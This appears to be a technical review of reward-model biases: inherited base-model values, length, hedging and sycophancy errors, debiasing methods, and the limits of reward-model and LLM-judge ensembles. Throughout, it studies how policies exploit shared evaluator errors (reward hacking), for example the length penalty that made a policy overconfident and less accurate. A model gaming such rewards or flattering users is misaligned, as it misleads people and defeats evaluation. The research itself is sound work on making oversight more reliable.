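The members of each T5 ensemble had the same architecture, text source and preference labels, so when they all rewarded long summaries or lists, we can't tell which of these was the cause. Public reward models vary more, because developers build them from different companies' language models and train them on different preference datasets. If they still make the same error, the cause may be a shared base model (the language model that a developer turns into a reward model), shared preference data, or habits that human raters bring to every dataset. Two audits from 2026 help separate these causes.

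### What reward models inherit from the base model

A reward model can score any response, even one that is a single token (a word or part of a word). *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduces *exhaustive token search*, which scores every token in the vocabulary as a response to one prompt. This ranks all the tokens without sampling. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

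*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) combined the method with word lists from psycholinguistics. One list, the Big Two dictionary, sorts words into agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). Another covers five moral values: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The study tested ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark. Each model scored the listed words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The study measured a model's preference for a category by the median rank of that category's words.

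Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "best" prompts than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "worst" prompts. The effect sizes were medium, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The highest-scoring tokens matter most for training. Among the top ten, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

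The results for moral values were less clear. Only words for care reversed their relative order between "best" and "worst" prompts, while words for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept theirs. This suggests that some of these differences reflect a model's tendency to score certain words highly regardless of the question.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves by comparing the log probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns from the Big Two list. They found the split between agency and communion in the instruction-tuned versions and also in the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained on human preferences.

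They also used the mathematics of RLHF to turn the difference between two language models into a reward. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a given reward has a known formula, and solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = c(x) + β log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)).

This is the reward with which RLHF would turn model π₁ into model π₂. In practice the log ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would produce, so Christian and colleagues weight it by the token's average probability under the two models. A token's score is then ½(p + q)(log q − log p), where p and q are its probabilities under π₁ and π₂. With Gemma 2 2B as π₁ and Llama 3.2 3B as π₂, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model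 size.

The public reward models differ in several ways at once, so retraining gives the most direct evidence. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. They used either the 77,000 preferences in Skywork v0.2, a public collection behind many open reward models, or between 13,000 and 106,000 from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. On Skywork, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Switching datasets made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, which had largely closed at about 100,000 pairs.

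That threshold may not hold for other models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned even more strongly toward communion than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap with the Llama-based ones remained at the largest amount of training data. A Llama-Gemma pair from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, though its training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. The retraining used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, and full fine-tuning might erase more of the bias inherited from the base model. The audit also measured one-word answers and did not train a policy on any of these rewards.

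### Five strong reward models and their errors

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models for errors that bear more directly on answer quality. Three are second-generation Skywork models that share a training pipeline but start from different base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth, an older model built on DeBERTa, is far less accurate than the others. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so preferring a wrong answer is clearly an error.

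The length test used school-level math problems and compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of about the same length (171 words on average) and with a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model would score the correct solution higher equally often in both cases. The overconfidence test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much less often it outscored an unhedged wrong answer. The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model ranked correctly without a suggestion from the user, then had the user suggest a wrong answer and counted how often the model scored agreement highest. The answer-order test moved the correct option among positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy.

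To measure sensitivity to style, Fein and colleagues computed how likely each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. They then took each model's figure, subtracted the median for the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward. A positive correlation means that the reward tends to be higher for text that is more typical of that language model than of the others. The last column gives the correlation for Qwen2.5-7B.

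| Reward model | Correct beats wrong, normal length | Correct beats wrong, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong user | Spread across answer positions (math) | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% | 7.6 points | 0.25 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% | 7.8 points | 0.24 |
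| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% | 17.2 points | 0.37 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% | 10.8 points | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% | 27.7 points | 0.18 |

DeBERTa and the four newer models have opposite length biases. DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward long answers, strong enough that padding raises its accuracy from chance to 84 percent. The four newer models penalize padding, so they more often score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that the developers overcorrected. An ensemble of the four newer models would share this error. Adding DeBERTa would offset some of it, but DeBERTa is much less accurate than the other models.

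All five models penalize hedging, and the penalty barely depends on whether the reward model can answer the question. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.8 percent of the time when it ranked the options correctly, and 98.7 percent of the time when it did not. Training a policy on any of these models would reward it for sounding certain, regardless of its accuracy.

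Answer order also affects the scores of all five models, but the favored position differs. When the options appeared in running text, DeBERTa favored the last, while the others favored the first. Averaging DeBERTa with one of the others would therefore cancel some of this bias, but averaging only the newer models would not.

The style correlations are modest, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. All five are positive for Qwen2.5-7B, though the largest, 0.37, would correspond to only about 14 percent of the variance in reward ranks. These positive correlations do not necessarily reflect an error, because Fein and colleagues did not hold quality constant in this test, and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may have been better than the rest.

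### Preference data and the habits of raters

Judging from the detailed style results, such preferences seem to depend more on a reward model's training data and pipeline than on its base model. The three Skywork models all gave lower rewards to text typical of Llama 2 7B, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.21. The correlation was close to zero for the AllenAI model and 0.16 for DeBERTa. Rewards from the model based on Qwen3 8B correlated less with its own base model's style (0.06) than with that of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17).

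*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about data. The study covered four reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on Skywork v0.2. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), a language model rewrote 100 answers to exaggerate only that feature, and three people judged each pair. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 percent of the time on lists.

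Bharadwaj and colleagues then checked 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list or similar structure, raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. People therefore mostly share the reward models' preference for lists, but the models favored jargon far more than people do. The five features' average correlation was 0.36 with the preferences of a strong reward model and −0.12 with human preferences in the controlled test. Changing from Gemma to Llama does not remove a bias that both learned from the same labels.

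Some of what reward models learn is specific to one dataset. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that memorization depended on which language model had written a response in the PRISM dataset, and on the wave in which users were recruited in the COMMUNITY dataset. Neither has much to do with human preference in general, and there is no reason to expect a reward model trained on other data to learn them. The same study found that reward models memorize exceptions to simple rules such as "longer is better" but apply the rule to responses unlike their training data, which are the kind a policy produces during optimization.

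Changing the dataset helps less when raters everywhere share a habit, such as preferring longer responses. In the test set of OpenAssistant, a public collection of rated conversations, the preferred response is the longer one in 66 percent of pairs, and the raters of Reddit summaries in the T5 experiments also tended to prefer longer ones. *What's In My Human Feedback?* extracted readable features from seven preference datasets and found that a small number of them explain most of the predictable preference signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten concepts in each of six datasets, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". If so few traits carry most of the signal, separately trained reward models may well learn the same ones.

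The penalty on hedging might be another such habit, since it appears in all five models of the 2026 audit, but this is a guess. The audit did not retrain any reward model, and a shared error could also come from overlapping datasets or from pretraining text that all the base models share.

### What a different seed, model family or dataset changes

For a developer who is choosing the members of an ensemble, the three sources call for different kinds of variety.

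| Source of the shared bias | New random seed | New model family | New preference dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Helps only if pretraining is repeated, and then only partly | Helps where the families lean in different directions | Little effect, though a larger dataset can narrow the gap |
| Same preference data | No effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Same habits of raters | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the new raters lack the habit |

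A new fine-tuning seed leaves the base model and the labels unchanged, so it does not affect any of the three. Repeating the pretraining helps somewhat, as the T5 pretrain ensembles showed.

Adding a reward model from another model family does not always reduce an ensemble's bias. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models lean in opposite directions on agency and communion, so averaging them would bring the ensemble closer to neutral. Gemma-based and Qwen-based models both lean toward communion, so an ensemble of those two would keep the bias. Two reward models with different data cards may also have learned from many of the same comparisons, because large public collections such as Skywork v0.2 are assembled from other datasets.

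None of these changes reliably corrects a bias that raters share. To correct it, a developer needs either a different kind of label, such as answers that a program can check, or a way to remove the bias from the reward itself.

### Removing a known bias directly

*ODIN* (2024), from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, was an early attempt to separate length from content. It gives a reward model two heads on the same internal features. Their sum has to predict the human choices through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term,

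|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where ρ is the correlation and L the response length, pushes the quality head r_Q toward zero correlation with length and the length head r_L toward a high one. A third term keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

With a 7-billion-parameter model and 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. At similar response lengths, GPT-4 and eight students preferred the resulting policies to those trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. But some length bias remained. When raters preferred the shorter response, the ordinary model agreed with them 39.3 percent of the time and *ODIN*'s quality head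 45.4 percent, both below chance. One possible reason is that the loss measures correlation across different prompts, while each choice is between two responses to the same prompt.

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect its final internal activations h for examples with a bias and for matching examples without it, and take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as the direction p of the bias. They then remove that direction before the model computes its reward:

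h′ = h − α(p · h)p, with α = 1 for full removal.

This works when a single direction captures most of the bias. The average loss from hedging fell from 22.6 points to nearly zero. For the AllenAI model, accuracy with padded correct answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, close to its accuracy at normal length. The effect on answer-order bias varied by model. On the math questions, DeBERTa's spread across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but the Llama-based Skywork model's spread didn't change.

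The method failed on sycophancy. On one benchmark, it cut the Qwen 8B model's agreement with wrong users from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but it also cut agreement with users who were right, on questions the reward model got wrong, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. The reward model seems to represent both kinds of agreement along much the same direction, so the method removes both. Model style was also hard to correct, apparently because it depends on many features at once.

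Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, the benchmark's successor, fell by less than one point after each correction. In best-of-64 selection, the length correction raised average accuracy on math problems from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy with the four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points.

Two months later, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), a group that overlapped with the audit's, showed in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can reduce the bias it targets and still make a policy worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against the Llama-based Skywork reward model from the audit, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty cut average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a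 set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Runs without the penalty showed neither change.

Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges add words, and that reward models already favor confident answers. This fits the audit, in which the same reward model deducted 27 points for a hedge. The experiment doesn't rule out that shorter answers also reduced accuracy somewhat by leaving less room to work out the answer.

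Lamparth and colleagues also retested an earlier correction that estimates how reward depends on length across all prompts and subtracts the trend. For responses to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the average strength of the correlation across prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and for three of them the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction. The correlation within a prompt is the one that affects the policy, because best-of-n and GRPO both compare responses to the same prompt.

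Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, even with access to the true reward, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes something useful. In their proof, the reward model, correction and test set stay the same, and changing only the starting policy can produce each of these outcomes. Distinguishing them requires optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring its quality and other biases, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed had reported all of this, although twelve had measured an improvement in the policy's outputs.

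## What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging shrinks only the errors that reward models don't share, so a developer needs to know how much error is left in the average and how much of it optimization can exploit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out both for best-of-n sampling, in which a developer samples K outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest mean score across several reward models.

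### Three parts of a score

After putting all the scores on a common scale, Afrin and Shihab write the score that reward model j gives to output a for prompt x as

rⱼ(x, a) = q(x, a) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, a).

Here q is the quality of the output. The offset bⱼ is the same for every output to the prompt, like the constant C(x) in a Bradley-Terry model, so it can't change which output scores highest. The error eⱼ varies with the output and averages zero over the outputs the generator produces for the prompt. A bias toward long answers is part of eⱼ, since it makes the error positive for long answers and negative for short ones.

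Suppose two reward models each overrate half of all outputs by 2 points and underrate the other half by 2 points. The effect of averaging their scores depends on how much the half that one model overrates overlaps with the half that the other overrates. In the table, disagreement is the average squared distance of the two scores from their mean.

| Errors of the two models | Error of the mean score | Outputs that the mean overrates by 2 points | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement |
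|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (both overrate the same half) | +2 or −2 | One in two | 4 | 0 |
| Independent | +2, 0 or −2 | One in four | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite (each overrates what the other underrates) | Always 0 | None | 0 | 4 |

Averaging two reward models removes none of their error if they make the same errors, and all of it if their errors are equal and opposite. If their errors are independent, badly overrated outputs become rarer but do not disappear. If five independent models each overrate half of all outputs, all five would overrate about one output in 32, and a search for high scores would tend to find those outputs.

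### The variance of the mean error

Real reward models usually fall somewhere between shared and independent errors. Let each of J models have error variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², and taking the mean divides the total by J²:

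Var(ē) = (1/J²)(Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

As J grows, the first term in the brackets goes to zero and the second goes to ρ. The variance therefore falls toward ρσ², and more models of the same kind can't push it lower. Dividing σ² by the variance of the mean gives the effective number of models, which is how many independent models would do equally well:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

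The denominator is known from survey sampling as Kish's design effect, which corrects for respondents who resemble one another.

If each model's error has variance σ² = 1 and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ = 0.4, the average of five models has an error variance of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. Averaging 5/2.6 = 1.92 independent models would give the same variance. Twenty models are equivalent to 2.33 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/0.4 = 2.5.

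The same ceiling appears when the measure is accuracy. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyze a pool of m models choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each model's margin in favor of the right answer is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance σ₀², and the margins of any two models have correlation η. The pool then chooses correctly with probability

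Φ(√(m/(σ₀²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ₀ = 1 and η = 0.4, one model is right 84 percent of the time, five are right 92 percent of the time, and an unlimited number would be right 94 percent of the time. Five independent models would reach 99 percent.

### What a search can exploit

Variance describes a typical output, but a search picks an unusual one. Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean error ē has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any λ > 0, the expected value of the largest of K such errors is then at most

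(log K)/λ + λv/2,

which is smallest at λ = √(2 log K/v), where it equals √(2v log K). The error of the winning output can't exceed the largest error among the candidates. Apart from the prompt offset, the winner's score therefore overstates its quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. The winner's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount, and here the offset cancels.

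The next table continues the example with ρ = 0.4. Its last column shows how many candidates an ensemble must choose among for its bound to reach that of a single model choosing among 64.

| Reward models | Variance v | Effective number | Bound on overstatement, K = 64 | Candidates needed for a bound of 2.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.88 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 2.08 | about 3,000 |
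| 20 | 0.43 | 2.33 | 1.89 | about 16,000 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 2.50 | 1.82 | 32,768 |

Going from one model to five lowers the bound by 28 percent. Adding more models, however many, lowers it by at most another 12 percent. A developer can lose the whole benefit by searching harder, but this takes a much larger K because the bound grows slowly with K.

These figures are upper limits, often loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of J, ρ and K, with 50,000 prompts each. The average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12 percent of its bound. The assumption about tails matters more for real reward models. Two ensembles can have the same variance while only one has rare, very large errors, and a long search finds those errors.

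### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared bias

Developers who penalize disagreement among reward models treat it as a sign of error. If all the models have the same offset for a prompt, the expected disagreement, measured as in the table of two-model errors, is

σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

Adding this to the variance of the mean error gives σ². Each model's error variance therefore splits into a part that stays in the mean and a part that averaging cancels, and disagreement measures only the second part. In the five-model example, the parts are 0.52 and 0.48.

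Disagreement alone doesn't tell a developer how much variance is left in the mean. That variance is σ² minus the disagreement, but σ² is the variance of the models' errors, and nobody can calculate an error without knowing the true quality. For example, five models with σ² = 0.6 and independent errors have a disagreement of 0.48, and so do five models with σ² = 6 and an error correlation of 0.9. The variance left in the mean is 0.12 in the first case and 5.52 in the second.

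Afrin and Shihab prove that no cleverer use of the scores gets around this. Take any function h(x, a) that averages zero over the outputs to a prompt. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every model's error:

q′ = q + h and eⱼ′ = eⱼ − h.

If five reward models all give long answers an extra point, long answers may really be a point better, or all five models may overrate them by a point. The scores would be the same in either case, as would anything a developer could calculate from them, so telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

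Agreement between judges is ambiguous in the same way. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists three possible causes: the models may have reasoned independently, trained on the same benchmark questions, or picked up the same tendencies from related training pipelines.

Judges' predictions can sometimes be checked against later outcomes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had language models predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and compares what they do. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the real outcomes. Without those outcomes, the agreement would have looked like good evidence that the predictions were right. By Kish's formula, a panel of 16 votes was equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6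 independent votes.

Disagreement among ensemble members can still reveal outputs that only some of them overrate, which is how the variance penalty helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels. Whether disagreement helps in choosing training data is less clear. Gleave and Irving found no benefit over random choice, and a small pilot by Afrin and Shihab was inconclusive. Over three training runs, policies trained with DPO on the prompts where the reward models disagreed most scored 0.023 higher on a held-out scorer than policies trained on random prompts (95 percent interval −0.023 to 0.069).

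### Estimating the shared error with two anchors

To measure the shared error, a developer needs an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The usual anchor is a held-out scorer, but it has its own error η, so its score is q + η. Subtracting that score from each reward model's score leaves eⱼ − η, so the same −η appears in every model's apparent error. If η is unrelated to the reward models' errors, the estimated variance of the mean error is too large by the variance of η. This extra variance looks exactly like a shared bias, while disagreement among the models stays the same.

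A second anchor, with error η₂, can remove this distortion. The developer calculates the ensemble's error relative to each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results:

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η₂) − Cov(ē, η₁) + Cov(η₁, η₂).

The last three terms are zero if the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with the ensemble's and with each other, which leaves the variance the developer wanted. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

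The correction is reliable only when its independence conditions hold. If an anchor shares the ensemble's bias toward long answers, its covariance with ē is positive and the estimate comes out too low, which hides the bias the method was meant to find. If the two anchors share an error that the ensemble doesn't have, the estimate comes out too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a held-out judge.

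Two learned anchors from different model families may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model as anchors. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K's math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two supposed measures of quality tended to rank outputs in opposite orders.

### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective number for an ensemble of four public reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. It was 1.56 for outputs from one small language model and 1.49 for outputs from another. Solving the formula for ρ gives an average correlation of a little over 0.5. Pairs of DeBERTa models had an effective number of only 1.09 to 1.16. The audit included no pairs from different families, so its results don't measure how much mixing families helps.

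These numbers depend on a single anchor, a Llama-based reward model. Independent noise in that anchor would make the effective number look too small, and errors the anchor shares with the ensemble would make it look too large.

A second audit avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and five reward models scored them. Afrin and Shihab evaluated all 31 possible ensembles on the same solutions, using 120 of the problems as the test set. Comparing every subset helps separate the effect of ensemble size from the effect of including one good model.

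Selecting solutions by the mean score of all five models gave a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single model did on average (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). With averaging, the top-scoring solution's score was also overstated by 0.107 less (interval 0.080 to 0.139), which is the more certain result. Even so, the top-scoring solution was correct for only 12 of the 120 test problems, although 44 problems had a correct solution among their 32 candidates.

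More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly help. Taking the minimum, penalizing disagreement and weighting by error covariances each found a correct solution for 13 problems, one more than the plain mean. CARE, which is designed to model hidden causes shared by the judges, found 11, and the single model that had done best on separate data found 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable, but with so few correct solutions, the test could have missed a modest advantage.

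Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a certificate, meaning a bound on the winner's error that holds with a stated probability. They took two solutions to each of 80 problems and used exact answer checking and the Llama-based reward model as the anchors. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for having only 80 pairs was about 0.61. The certificate was valid but not useful, because in all 855 combinations of ensemble, combining rule and K, the bound was no tighter than the limit already set by the range of the scores. Making the allowance as small as the variance would take about 100,000 pairs.

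A small set of outputs with trusted scores may be more useful for choosing weights than for proving guarantees. Wang and colleagues fit the weights of their pool to maximize the true reward on such a set. A model whose scores tend to fall as the true reward rises can then receive a negative weight, which no rule based only on agreement would give it.

### Panels of language-model judges

Developers also use general language models as judges, and several studies have measured how much their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391,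 which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

All judges tend to fail on hard questions, which would produce some correlation between their errors even without a shared bias. To check this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the original correlation.

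The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, and its best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy gained 0.2 percentage points. On a task closer to reward modeling, choosing the better of two responses from RewardBench, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

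Using more judges hasn't raised these numbers much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the three language-inference datasets that Kohli used and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes when they counted answers as right or wrong. When they instead compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread of human answers, the same 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people.

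Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate judges do not make the best panel because they tend to make the same errors. Starting from the five or seven best judges, they replaced at most two with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. This made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the replacements using the same questions they used to measure accuracy, so part of this small gain may not carry over to new questions.

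*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports how strongly judges' errors were correlated on a commercial task at Amazon. Seven models, each with three different prompts, served as 21 judges of whether a product's description supported a stated attribute, such as its color. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for the same model under two prompts and 0.34 for two different models. The average over all pairs was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts.

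The 0.53 comes from asking the same model twice. Kohli found that errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between different models from the same company, only slightly higher than the 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent, though using a different model is still better than using a new prompt.

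A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The panel of 21 judges at Amazon reached about 95 percent accuracy, while the best single judge reached 92.1 percent. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89 percent of the reference labels without review because the panel's majority agreed with them, which somewhat favors the panel in this comparison. An expert checked 400 of those labels and overturned 3 percent, and none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed.

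### Training a policy on a biased ensemble

Unlike best-of-n, which leaves the generator unchanged, training changes the probability of every output. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, from Apple, uses this formula to study ensembles whose members are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of its optimal policy approaches that of the optimal policy for r̄, the average reward over that distribution. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reward models.

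If r̄ equals the true reward, a large ensemble works as well as knowing the true reward. But if every member overrates an output by 1 point, that output's odds against a correctly scored one rise by a factor of exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 for λ = 1, 55 for λ = 0.25 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. A stronger KL penalty (larger λ) reduces this factor, but adding reward models with the same bias doesn't.

The theorem describes the exact optimum, and real training may fall well short of it. In the Apple experiments, policies trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO gained clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, although best-of-n came close. Those experiments did not include ensembles.

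Afrin and Shihab's search bounds assume that errors average zero over the generator's outputs, so they do not cover a policy that keeps training against the scores. The bounds can be extended to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given all earlier results. Each training update makes overrated outputs more likely, which pushes the average error above zero and can move the policy to outputs where the variances and correlations differ. An effective number measured on the starting model's outputs may not hold after training, so a developer would have to measure it again on the trained policy's outputs.

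## Adding a CLIP score to a preference reward in image generation

An ensemble of similar reward models keeps any error its members share, so developers of image generators often add a different kind of reward. They commonly pair a human-preference score with a CLIP score, which comes from a model trained on web captions instead of preference labels. In *DanceGRPO*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that generators trained only on HPS-v2.1, an update of HPSv2, tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images, and that adding a CLIP score kept the images more realistic.

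DanceGRPO applies GRPO to models that turn random noise into an image over a few dozen steps. In generators such as FLUX, an open model from Black Forest Labs, these steps are normally deterministic, so the same prompt and starting noise give the same image. DanceGRPO adds fresh noise during the steps so that the images can differ. It generates 12 images per prompt, scores them once finished, and applies each image's advantage to all the steps it trains on. Xue and colleagues used no KL penalty by default because leaving it out made little difference in their runs.

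### Measured results and sample images

They trained two generators, FLUX and the much older Stable Diffusion v1.4, with one reward and with two. Neither PickScore nor GenEval was a training reward. GenEval uses prompts that specify objects, colors, counts and positions, then checks the generated images with an object detector.

| Generator and training reward | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
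|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, original | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| Stable Diffusion, HPS-v2.1 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| Stable Diffusion, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX, original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| FLUX, HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| FLUX, HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

On FLUX, training on HPS-v2.1 alone made the model worse at following prompts, and its GenEval score fell by about 10 points out of 100. With the CLIP score added, GenEval rose slightly above the original model's level, and the model kept a little over half of its HPS-v2.1 gain. On Stable Diffusion, by contrast, HPS-v2.1 alone raised all four scores, and adding CLIP left GenEval unchanged. One possible reason is that HPSv2's training images came from generators about as old as Stable Diffusion, so FLUX's images were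 less like those HPSv2 was trained on.

For both generators, PickScore was highest for the model trained on HPS-v2.1 alone, even though the FLUX model trained this way had become worse at following prompts. A developer who used PickScore as the only held-out scorer would have dropped the CLIP term.

The evidence for the oily look is a figure of images for the prompt "A photo of cup" and further sample images from three generators. The table doesn't measure it, and the paper gives no rating of how natural the images looked. In the human evaluation, which covers 240 prompts for FLUX, artists preferred images made after reinforcement learning to those made before it. The evaluation doesn't compare training with and without the CLIP score.

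In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring the look. They also trained FLUX on HPSv2 alone and on HPSv2 plus CLIP. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether each image meets specific requirements. Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 83 percent of the 400 items checked. On the visual style requirements, the original FLUX scored 83.9, the model trained on HPSv2 alone 75.2, and the model trained on both rewards 84.9. Separate measurements of the original FLUX differ by about one point on style, so the drop of nearly nine points with HPSv2 alone is too large to be noise.

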